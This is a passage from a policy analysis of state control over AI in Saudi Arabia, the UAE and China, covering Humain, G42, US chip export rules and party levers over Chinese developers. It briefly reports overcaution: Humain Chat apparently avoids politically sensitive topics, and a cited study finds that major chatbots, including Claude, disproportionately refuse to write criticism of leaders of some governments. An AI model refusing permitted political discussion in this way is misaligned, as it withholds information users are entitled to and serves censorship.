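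Humain extends this arrangement to computing. By October 2025, the PIF had transferred an earlier AI company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, to Humain (PIF, 2025), and Aramco's AI assets are now moving there too. According to the launch announcement, Humain is also responsible for streamlining the country's data centre projects and buying hardware. Saudi companies that want many AI chips may increasingly have to get them from Humain.

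The company can also do favours for other businesses. Hancock reports Amin as saying that its planned $10 billion venture fund will back only firms that agree to use Saudi data centres or hire in the country. According to الاقتصادية's *هيوماين السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), an article in a Saudi business daily that cites unnamed sources, Humain is building 250 megawatts of data centres with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company. Both are normal business practices, but they give private owners another reason to stay on good terms with Humain's chairman.

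Humain may not add much to the crown prince's power. By 2025 he already controlled the PIF, the cabinet and the security services, and could have told Aramco what to do with its AI assets without merging them into Humain. The company probably makes his existing control of AI tidier and harder for a future rival to contest.

### SDAIA and the state's data

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which King Salman created in 2019, holds the government's records, not Humain. SDAIA took over the National Information Center, which hosts government databases and used to belong to the security apparatus. It also runs Tawakkalna, an app that first issued movement permits during the pandemic and now stores people's official documents. The crown prince chairs SDAIA's board as well.

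ALLaM began at SDAIA. According to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a test of the model, Humain, a commercial company, adopted the 34-billion-parameter version and built Humain Chat on it. SDAIA still enforces Saudi Arabia's data protection law, including against Humain.

The division of labour offers some protection. A Humain engineer cannot look up a citizen's police file just because the state owns both organisations; somebody would have to arrange access. But the crown prince has authority over both sides of such an arrangement, much as Tahnoon does in Abu Dhabi.

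### What Humain Chat avoids

There is a good case for an Arabic chatbot because most language models learn mainly from English text and often miss the nuances of Arabic, which has nearly 500 million speakers and many dialects. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* rates the Saudi model highly on dialects and on switching between languages.

Humain opened the chatbot to users in Saudi Arabia in August 2025, advertising a model "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage", according to The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025). Following those values could mean refusing to write pornography, as many users would want, and also refusing to discuss the crown prince. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, writes that ALLaM is designed to avoid "culturally and politically sensitive topics", but doesn't list the topics or give an example of a refused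 question. Gizmodo relays Bloomberg's reasonable but unproven suggestion that Humain Chat may comply with government censorship requests because a government agency started the project.

A design that avoids politics is second-grade evidence because it is a control built into a product Humain has released. Third-grade evidence would be easy to collect. Someone in Saudi Arabia could ask Humain Chat a hundred times who ordered the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul in 2018, and publish the answers. Such tests are rare partly because of the risk to that person.

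The closest thing to a political test covers a smaller model, an open preview of ALLaM with 7 billion parameters. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on the successor to Abu Dhabi's Jais, reports safety scores for this preview and other Arabic models. The preview scored 93.9 on "governmental" questions and 96.0 on "oppositional" ones, both among the higher results. But one marking criterion is whether an answer confirms "the country's narrative" and affirms its sovereign rights and historical claims. A model can lose marks for an accurate answer that contradicts the government, so a high score may partly measure how closely the model follows the government's position. The preview scored only 45.0 on AraSafe, another Arabic safety benchmark. This may mean its developers paid more attention to politics than to other risks, although one low score is weak evidence.

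Foreign chatbots are not a neutral standard either. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The study found that major chatbots, including Claude, are more likely to refuse to write criticism of leaders in countries such as Saudi Arabia and China. A test of Humain Chat would therefore have to show that it refuses more often than its American competitors, or refuses different questions.

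State ownership makes a clearer difference to who holds the record of what people ask. If someone asks Humain Chat about Khashoggi, the record goes to a company that the crown prince chairs, whereas an American chatbot would leave it with a foreign company. Humain says the service fully complies with Saudi data protection rules, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*, but the state writes those rules and makes exceptions for security. There is no public evidence that Humain has passed a conversation to the police, though a Saudi user would still be sensible to assume that it could.

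### Surveillance and speech cases outside Humain

Saudi courts were imposing long sentences for online speech well before Humain existed. Police arrested Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, in January 2021 while she was on holiday in the kingdom. She had followed and reposted Saudi activists on Twitter. A court sentenced her to six years in prison, and in August 2022 an appeal court raised this to 34. Later rulings shortened the sentence, and she left prison in February 2025. In July 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts on YouTube and X, where his accounts had about ten followers in total. An appeal court overturned the death sentence, and he then received 30 years in prison.

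The authorities have not explained how they found him. They may have used software to find his account, which had ten followers, but an informer, a neighbour or a search of his phone could also have led them to it. The best-documented case of Saudi spying on a social network relied on people inside the company. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors accuse a second employee, who fled to Saudi Arabia, of looking up the private data of thousands of users.

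The Saudi state uses AI to watch crowds at the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. SDAIA and the interior ministry run a system there called Baseer, which analyses camera footage to count people and warn of dangerous crowding. The system has an obvious safety purpose, because the Hajj has had repeated fatal crushes, including one in 2015 that killed more than 2,000 people by some counts. The authorities could also use the same cameras and staff to follow a person through a crowd. A 2022 law gave them access to more footage by requiring many businesses and public buildings to install cameras and provide recordings on request.

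Baseer is third-grade evidence that the state uses AI surveillance. The prison sentences are strong evidence of repression, but not of AI's role in it. Neither Baseer nor the sentences can be traced to Humain, which doesn't advertise anything like Presight's policing suite. The courts and the interior ministry could operate much as they do now without Humain.

Humain may become more involved later. It offers AI to the public sector as well as to companies, and SDAIA will need somewhere to run larger models. A contract to host SDAIA's camera analysis would be the document to look for, because it would connect Humain to the part of the state that conducts surveillance.

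### The economic case, and what Humain has built

The main official argument for Humain is economic diversification. Saudi Arabia depends on oil and should look for other sources of income. It has plenty of energy and land for data centres and, according to Kahn, expects to run AI software for 30 per cent less than it would cost in the United States. But the PIF alone accounted for 11 per cent of non-oil economic output in 2025, by its own figures, so diversifying away from oil can still leave the economy dependent on the crown prince's fund.

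Humain's plans are far ahead of construction. In September 2026 it was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030, and by November the target was 3 gigawatts. (Operators measure data centres by the electrical power they can use, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts.) Hancock cites official figures that put the capacity of all data centres in Saudi Arabia at 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, less than a sixth of Humain's November target.

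Kahn's list of deals from 2025 includes a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI, and agreements to deploy 500 megawatts of chips from AMD and 200 megawatts from Qualcomm. Adding these figures together could in principle count the same capacity twice, because xAI is a tenant while AMD and Qualcomm are suppliers.

Loans are better evidence than partnership announcements because a lender has committed money. In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' company blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips with a capacity of about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could support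 1 gigawatt.

The grid that the loans pay for could supply 40 times as many chips as they cover. Starting with the grid is sensible, because substations take years to build and chips go out of date quickly. But someone still has to buy the remaining 975 megawatts of chips. At the rate implied by the loan, chips for the full 3 gigawatts would cost about $35 billion, more than 13 times Aramco's cash contribution, and the total could be higher if the loan covers only part of the price. The lender is hardly an independent judge of the plan, since its chairman is Saudi Arabia's economy minister and the crown prince chairs its parent body, the National Development Fund.

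Much of the new capacity will also serve foreigners. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain has promised at least another 50 megawatts to Cohere, a Canadian developer, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. Renting out chips brings in money, but Saudi ministries can't use the chips while a tenant is using them. Humain also needs Washington's permission to import the most advanced American chips, whoever the tenant is.

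## How far American chips limit the Gulf companies' independence

G42 and Humain both plan their data centres around chips that American companies design, above all Nvidia, and the US government decides who may have them. Export controls run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf since November 2023. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that the controls still apply to a chip after delivery, "in perpetuity". A foreign data centre operator can be liable if its tenants, or their own tenants, include restricted users.

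### Microsoft's stake and the break with China

Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in April 2024, on unusual conditions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding, unpublished agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use. The Biden administration supported the deal while tightening chip controls elsewhere, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

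In return, G42 had to give up much of its Chinese business. It had built infrastructure with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and American officials worried that China could get US technology through G42. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said in late 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42's agreement with Microsoft included a commitment to remove Chinese equipment.

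Senate Banking Democrats doubt that G42's break with China was complete. They cite a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over G42's China fund. If CSIS is right that Tahnoon oversees Lunate, the investments moved from one of his companies to another. The objection is fair, but equipment matters more than shares for the security of a data centre, because a holding in a Chinese company gives Beijing no way into a server in Abu Dhabi. The Democrats also cite press reports, which outsiders can't check, that American intelligence had caught G42 supplying technology that helped China improve its missiles.

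G42's break with Chinese suppliers probably reduced China's opportunities to watch or disrupt Emirati systems. But G42 made the break to satisfy another foreign power, and it left Abu Dhabi with fewer suppliers to choose from. Belli judges a project by whether it leaves a country freer to switch providers, and by that standard the break made Abu Dhabi less independent.

### The supply of chips since May 2025

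In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which let some countries buy unlimited chips, capped purchases by others, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and barred the rest from buying any. The Trump administration withdrew the framework on 13 May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. The older licence requirement remained, and in May 2026 BIS confirmed that it covers companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate, as Wise explains in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

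The same week, President Trump visited the Gulf, and the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and most of the rest would go to American companies operating in the UAE. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still listed the first 200 megawatts as expected that year.

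Permission to export came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its licence covered about 6 per cent of the plan. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) puts Humain's 84-megawatt agreement with Nvidia at about 27,000 chips. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need roughly 110 megawatts, about 2 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. The campus will need American chips for many years until it is full, and replacements after that.

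The United States sharply loosened its export controls on the UAE in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can also receive them without one. The rule also moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to military and dual-use goods. The UAE is the only member of this group outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). Saudi Arabia isn't in the group, and Humain still needs licences.

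But G42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS says otherwise. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are expected to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The approvals for Emirati agencies and American companies have no end date. The rule doesn't define what would make G42 American. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says G42 is considering selling some shares to American investors, but it's unclear whether that would be enough. Moving its legal headquarters to the United States might satisfy Washington and still leave Tahnoon in control. G42 is supposed to secure Emirati independence, but it may have to become American to keep its current terms of supply.

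Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some commentary on the rule inaccurate. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company expects the change to make AI more secure.

### How G42's monitoring is meant to work

American officials worry mainly that somebody will ship the Gulf's chips on to China, or that a Chinese company will use them remotely. In February 2026 G42 announced a monitoring system, the Assurance Compute Framework, to address both worries. The announcement describes what the company intends to build, so it isn't evidence that the system works.

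The chips sit inside what G42 calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of the US and Emirati governments. G42 screens the staff, restricts who can enter the building or log in, separates regulated systems from others, and keeps continuous logs. Much of this is standard in secure data centres.

On top of this, G42 plans to verify where each chip is. It doesn't say how, but one known method measures how fast a chip replies to a server at a trusted location. The server sends a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

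distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it. A chip moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. To find that out, G42 intends to use cryptography to track work in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes and produces. Such a record could show how much computing an approved customer used, in a form that is hard to alter. It might not include the text, and a count of tokens would look much the same whether a model was summarising geological surveys or dissidents' messages.

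G42 says it will combine this information into a "common operating picture" of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Its announcement mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean regular reports, inspections or a live feed, but does not promise American officials direct access. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, still said the approach could give policymakers "unprecedented" confidence about access to the clusters, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

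An obvious weakness is that G42 would run the system that checks on it. The Senate Democrats object that the company could define the standards to suit its own future purchases. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but one official can't audit a gigawatt of computing without relying heavily on the operator's records.

Washington also tightened its export rules on 16 November 2026, when it announced that advanced chips will need a licence if they are going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and that operators must check whether anyone from an embargoed country controls their customers. The rule takes effect in 90 days. It presumably applies to G42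 too, since the July approval does not override restrictions on particular users.

### Who can cut off, watch or shape these systems

The United States can cut off the Gulf companies, though how quickly would depend on what it cut. Shipments of new chips would stop as soon as BIS changed its rules. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would probably keep running, because Nvidia says it builds no remote kill switch into them. G42 could use them to run Falcon, Jais or K2, the Emirati open-weight models, for several years, until hardware failures and a lack of spare parts made that impossible. Access to American models could end within days, as it did for foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Stargate UAE gives little protection against that, because its capacity is for OpenAI, which must obey American orders about whom it serves.

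The UAE has a fallback for work that an older or smaller model can do. It is less protected for work that needs a frontier model, and the break with Huawei removed the most plausible alternative supplier of chips. Saudi Arabia can fall back on ALLaM, but it has fewer American chip approvals and has built less computing capacity to run the model.

The Gulf companies may have become more exposed to American surveillance. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities with a valid warrant demand data that an American provider controls, even if the servers are abroad. G42 brought some of its applications closer to that law's reach when it moved them to Microsoft's cloud, unless it encrypts the data and keeps the keys itself. American surveillance law also allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications with the help of American providers. G42's own data centres are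 less exposed, and the planned monitoring seems to cover chips and customers more than the content of the customers' work.

The UAE can still watch the users of its own systems. The logs that G42 keeps for Washington would also show G42 which customers are computing, when, and how much. Tahnoon's company would therefore have a record of use by any local start-up or rival branch of the elite that rents these chips.

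Chips barely affect the third power, the power to shape what an AI system tells people, because Nvidia hardware runs censored and uncensored models equally well. OpenAI decides the basic behaviour of the models it runs in Stargate UAE, while Emirati developers decide how Falcon answers and Humain decides how ALLaM does. The national models limit foreign influence over what AI tells people to the extent that people use them, but the Gulf could have had these models without a 5-gigawatt campus.

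### Gulf money in Washington

The Gulf states can also influence American decisions. MGX, which already had stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, acquired 15 per cent of TikTok's US business in January 2026. Such holdings give American companies and their investors a reason to argue for good relations with Abu Dhabi. This is normal lobbying power, which British pension funds and Japanese carmakers also have.

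MGX's dealings with the Trump family are much less normal. In the spring of 2025 MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, and to pay in USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token, worth one dollar. World Liberty Financial, the Trump family company in which Tahnoon had already agreed to buy a 49 per cent stake, issues USD1. The family of Steve Witkoff, the president's envoy to the Middle East, co-founded the company.

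A stablecoin issuer takes in a dollar for each token, invests it and keeps the interest. As long as Binance held the tokens, World Liberty could earn interest on about $2 billion. The Democrats quote Bloomberg's estimate that a 4 per cent return would produce $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family. They also write that the transaction raised World Liberty's market capitalisation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. The increase is almost exactly the $2 billion that MGX spent, so the figure is evidently the value of the tokens in circulation, not of the company. The families gained more directly from the purchase of the 49 per cent stake, which by the Democrats' account sent at least $187 million to Trump entities up front and at least $31 million to Witkoff entities.

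Their report lists ten policy actions since 2025 that helped the UAE, including the withdrawal of the diffusion framework, the chip licences and the approval of G42's investment in Cerebras. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, extended the accusation to the July rule. The rule promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a promise that *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) mentions alongside the company's use of USD1.

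When The Wall Street Journal revealed Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty in January 2026, a company spokesman said the deal had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in it. Trump said he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House has maintained that there is no conflict of interest because his children manage his assets. None of them disputed the payment in these replies, and a president can learn who has paid his family even if he didn't negotiate the deal.

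The policies have other possible explanations. Withdrawing the framework also helped dozens of countries with no known stake in World Liberty, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for the withdrawal. The Biden administration had supported G42's partnership with Microsoft before World Liberty existed. Humain received a licence the same size as G42's on the same day. One of the ten "actions" was an announcement by G42 that it had launched its monitoring system.

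The July rule is harder to explain this way, because it favoured the UAE over Saudi Arabia and named MGX. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives two substantial reasons: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American operations against Iran. The sentence about MGX is odder, but MGX is also one of the largest foreign investors in American AI, which could explain it. The evidence shows a serious conflict of interest, but not whether the money changed any decision.

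### Bargaining power or a new dependence

On the optimistic view, the Gulf is gaining bargaining power. American AI companies need capital, electricity and sites where they can build quickly, all of which Abu Dhabi has. Washington also wants to keep Abu Dhabi away from Huawei. In about eighteen months, the UAE went from facing a cap on chips to receiving them without a licence. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, tells Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the region is "solid and institutional" because the deals rest on agreements between governments. If Washington closed the campus, the UAE would lose computing power, but so would OpenAI and Microsoft.

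But Washington could penalise G42 without closing the campus. American companies are due to receive most of the chips, and their permission is separate from G42's. If Washington let G42's approval lapse in April 2027, Microsoft could keep operating on the campus. The mutual dependence mostly protects the American tenants, and it protects G42 only as far as they need its buildings, power and goodwill.

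Recent events in Washington also show how much the Gulf now depends on American politics. Jensen Huang, who had promoted sovereign AI to Gulf leaders in person, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 amid a scandal over a data centre company accused of diverting chips to China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how customers use its chips. Members of Congress want to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule on remote access, apparently bypassing the commerce secretary, who is responsible for export controls.

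The two views are compatible if bargaining power means getting better terms from a supplier and independence means being able to do without that supplier. Abu Dhabi has clearly gained bargaining power but little independence, and the more it builds around Nvidia's chips and software, the more expensive it becomes to switch suppliers. Humain has less of both, although its smaller commitment also leaves it with less to lose. Even if the World Liberty investment did buy influence, that would support the view that Abu Dhabi is dependent, because a country only has to buy another government's goodwill when it needs it.

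### Conditions that protect the chips, and citizens they leave out

American leverage matters to people living in the Gulf mainly if it also limits what their rulers may do with the technology, but the published conditions are overwhelmingly about preventing the diversion of chips to China and other adversaries.

The July rule does not mention human rights or surveillance of the UAE's population. It approves the country's government agencies as a category, naming the defence ministry and armed forces as examples and excluding none, so the interior ministry and the state security service appear to qualify. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically, probably because they are harder to keep track of. Egan, Leiter and colleagues stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) that restrictions on particular end uses and end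 users still apply. These mainly cover weapons programmes, certain foreign military and intelligence users, and blacklisted companies. A security agency that used its chips to identify faces at a funeral in Sharjah would not obviously break any of them.

Since 2020, BIS has told officials to consider human rights risks when they review most export applications. These reviews probably never stopped a chip shipment to the Gulf, but where no licence is needed, there is no longer an application to review. The rule also lists crime-control goods, which include some police equipment, among the items that Emirati agencies may now receive more easily. That change may be small in practice, because a general restriction has long reserved most such exceptions for a short list of allies.

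G42's monitoring has the same gap. It would check for "authorized end-use", and an Emirati police force is an authorised user. A system that can detect a hidden Chinese customer could also record how much computing the police used, and for which application, but the United States would have to ask for that information and has shown no public sign of wanting it. It could also blacklist an abusive company after the fact, as it did in 2021 with NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware.

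Microsoft's agreement with G42 is the most likely place to find a stricter condition, because it covers responsible use as well as security. Outsiders haven't seen the text, so they can't tell whether it forbids mass surveillance or merely requires G42 to obey local law, which would permit a great deal. Microsoft has enforced a limit on mass surveillance elsewhere. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after journalists reported that Israeli military intelligence was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The journalists relied on leaked documents and interviews with insiders, and anyone providing similar evidence from inside an Emirati ministry would take a far greater risk.

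## How the Chinese Communist Party controls AI companies it does not own

China's leading AI developers have no owner comparable to Tahnoon or the PIF. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trades on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges, and foreign funds own much of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the chatbot Doubao. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund built by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its market value had reached $95 billion by June, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

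Many of China's best AI specialists emerged after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at private technology giants and start-ups, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Private investors also bore the losses of companies that failed. According to Sayari (2026), an American company that analyses corporate records, party leader Xi Jinping probably wanted a symbiotic relationship with technology and media companies, and the party acted once they had grown very large. The party now has several ways to control these companies, most of which apply only to certain decisions.

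### Golden shares in ByteDance and Alibaba

In 2021 three state bodies jointly bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an official from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Oster and Osawa predicted at the time that the state would do the same with other owners of content platforms. It did so with Alibaba on 4 January 2023, when an entity under the CAC's investment fund bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou, and the subsidiary appointed a new director named Zhou Mo. The CAC has a mid-level official of the same name, according to the NZ Herald.

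The state has used such stakes in private news and content companies since 2015, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content. A director sees board papers, so the stake keeps officials informed, and the right to review content can work as a veto over what a platform publishes. The Financial Times reported that the charter of a ByteDance subsidiary also lets the state's director choose its chief censor. But one director in three can't outvote the others. The terms of many of these deals are secret.

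At a hearing in March 2023, a US congressman cited the ByteDance shares as evidence that the party controls TikTok. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, denied this (The Wire China, 2023). The shares are good evidence that the party has a say over content inside China, but weaker evidence that it has a say over the company's other activities.

Golden shares are even weaker evidence about AI. The scheme grew out of a 2017 CAC order to internet news providers, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*, and Alibaba's Guangzhou stake was aimed at the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. Qwen is developed by Alibaba's cloud division, a separate business. The two are becoming less separate, because the UCWeb team also created Quark, a search app that Alibaba relaunched as an AI assistant in 2025. Even so, there is no public record of a state-appointed director blocking or changing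 an AI model at either company.

### Party committees

Chinese company law requires firms to let party members organise at work, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever there are at least three members. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it has the smaller formal role of guiding the firm, checking that it obeys the law and looking after party members.

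Since 2017 ByteDance has had a party committee, whose first secretary was also the company's editor-in-chief. In April 2018 regulators shut down the company's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, for vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to strengthen party work, give the editor-in-chief more authority, and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Although the committee had not prevented the offence, it gave regulators a channel into the company and an executive whose job was to carry out their demands.

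A party committee mainly keeps officials informed. Its members know which projects are under way and who is unhappy, and they can report this without going through the chief executive. Companies also use the committee to learn early what regulators want and to ask for favours. Hangzhou, the home city of Alibaba and DeepSeek, went further in 2019 and sent officials to work with 100 companies, including Alibaba. The city said the officials would help cut red tape. That may well be true, but officials who hear about a company's problems also learn a lot about the company. Neither committees nor companies publish minutes, so outsiders can confirm that a committee exists far more easily than they can identify a decision it changed.

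### State money in Zhipu and DeepSeek

Among the leading developers, Zhipu has the most visible investment from city governments. In January 2025 the US government put it on a trade blacklist, which cut it off from American technology. In March alone, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million), and Shanghai state investors added another billion yuan in July. Cities generally want offices, jobs and tax revenue from such investments. As shareholders they receive information and can make their views heard, but Zhipu's founders and their allies were still its largest voting bloc when it listed.

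Stakes held by several cities are also a poor way for one ruler to control a company, because the cities have competing interests. Officials in Hangzhou and Shanghai would each like Zhipu to expand in their own city. The cities' stakes increase the state's influence over Zhipu, but some of that influence goes to local officials rather than to Xi.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Jiang reports that Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own. There had been speculation that the Big Fund, the state's semiconductor investment fund, would lead the round instead. According to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), every outside investor except the national AI fund paid into a partnership that Liang manages, and got no votes. The AI fund contributed about 980 million yuan, which would buy about a quarter of 1 per cent of the company at its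 valuation of 400 billion yuan. Exempting such a small investor from the terms the others accepted resembles a golden share, although neither side has said whether the fund has any special rights.

State investors were much more prominent in the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. They supplied 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in the first round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* as summarised in Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports from company filings that the vehicle for this round owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If each investor's share of the vehicle matches its money, the state investors' part of DeepSeek from this round is:

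27% × 17.3% = 4.7%

The investors' stake in DeepSeek carries no votes. The founder Liang's own company has kept 0.0001 per cent of the investment vehicle, presumably as the partner that manages it. A golden share likewise gives a tiny holding decisive rights, and Liang is using that principle to deny his investors control.

Some of those investors have other ways to influence DeepSeek. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and networks that a developer may need. Citic Securities, whose affiliate was among the five largest contributors, is preparing DeepSeek to list on Shanghai's STAR market, 郑 writes. China's securities regulator must approve the listing, so the state can block Liang's other investors from cashing out that way, even if it never wins a vote on his board.

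Chinese AI developers that need billions of dollars increasingly have to raise the money at home, because Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI and Beijing has moved to limit American stakes in companies with sensitive technology.

### Contracts and computing power

Before its stock market listing, Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers. This service suits government offices and state-owned companies, which don't want their documents on anyone else's machines. Other developers sell to the security side of the state; iFlytek, for example, sells to police and courts. Commercial developers have little reason to build good models in Uyghur or Tibetan, but *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that the state is paying for them with the explicit aim of monitoring communication in those languages.

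Officials also influence the supply of compute. Several Chinese cities issue vouchers that cover part of what start-ups pay to rent chips. In late 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and the CAC had already pressed large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia products. A company that spends its own money has more freedom, which is one reason DeepSeek's private money mattered.

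Officials can withhold subsidies and contracts, which helps them deter defiance more than it helps them direct what developers do. A developer can refuse a ministry's request, but it risks losing the ministry as a customer. Most of the evidence shows that officials could punish developers this way, not that they have. It is easy to find subsidies and contracts, but hard to find a developer that lost one for disobedience.

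### Travel limits on researchers

The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that in early 2025 DeepSeek's executives restricted some researchers' foreign travel, and the government of Zhejiang, the company's home province, began screening investors before they could meet its leaders. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, employees had to hand in their passports, and it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this. Who gave the order matters because a company could have commercial reasons to restrict travel. An American laboratory might also worry about rivals poaching its staff at a conference, though it could not lawfully keep their passports.

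That explanation became much less plausible as the practice spread. By May 2026 leading researchers at several other private firms faced similar requests, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which relies on Bloomberg. On 15 September new regulations took effect that let the authorities stop anyone who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security from leaving. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) notes that the power covers founders as well as engineers.

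Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. The official aim is to stop technology leaking abroad. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) mentions a suspicion that the government wants to prevent whole families from fleeing. The authorities call the rule an approval process, not a ban, and it isn't clear whether it applies to the families of everyone on the list.

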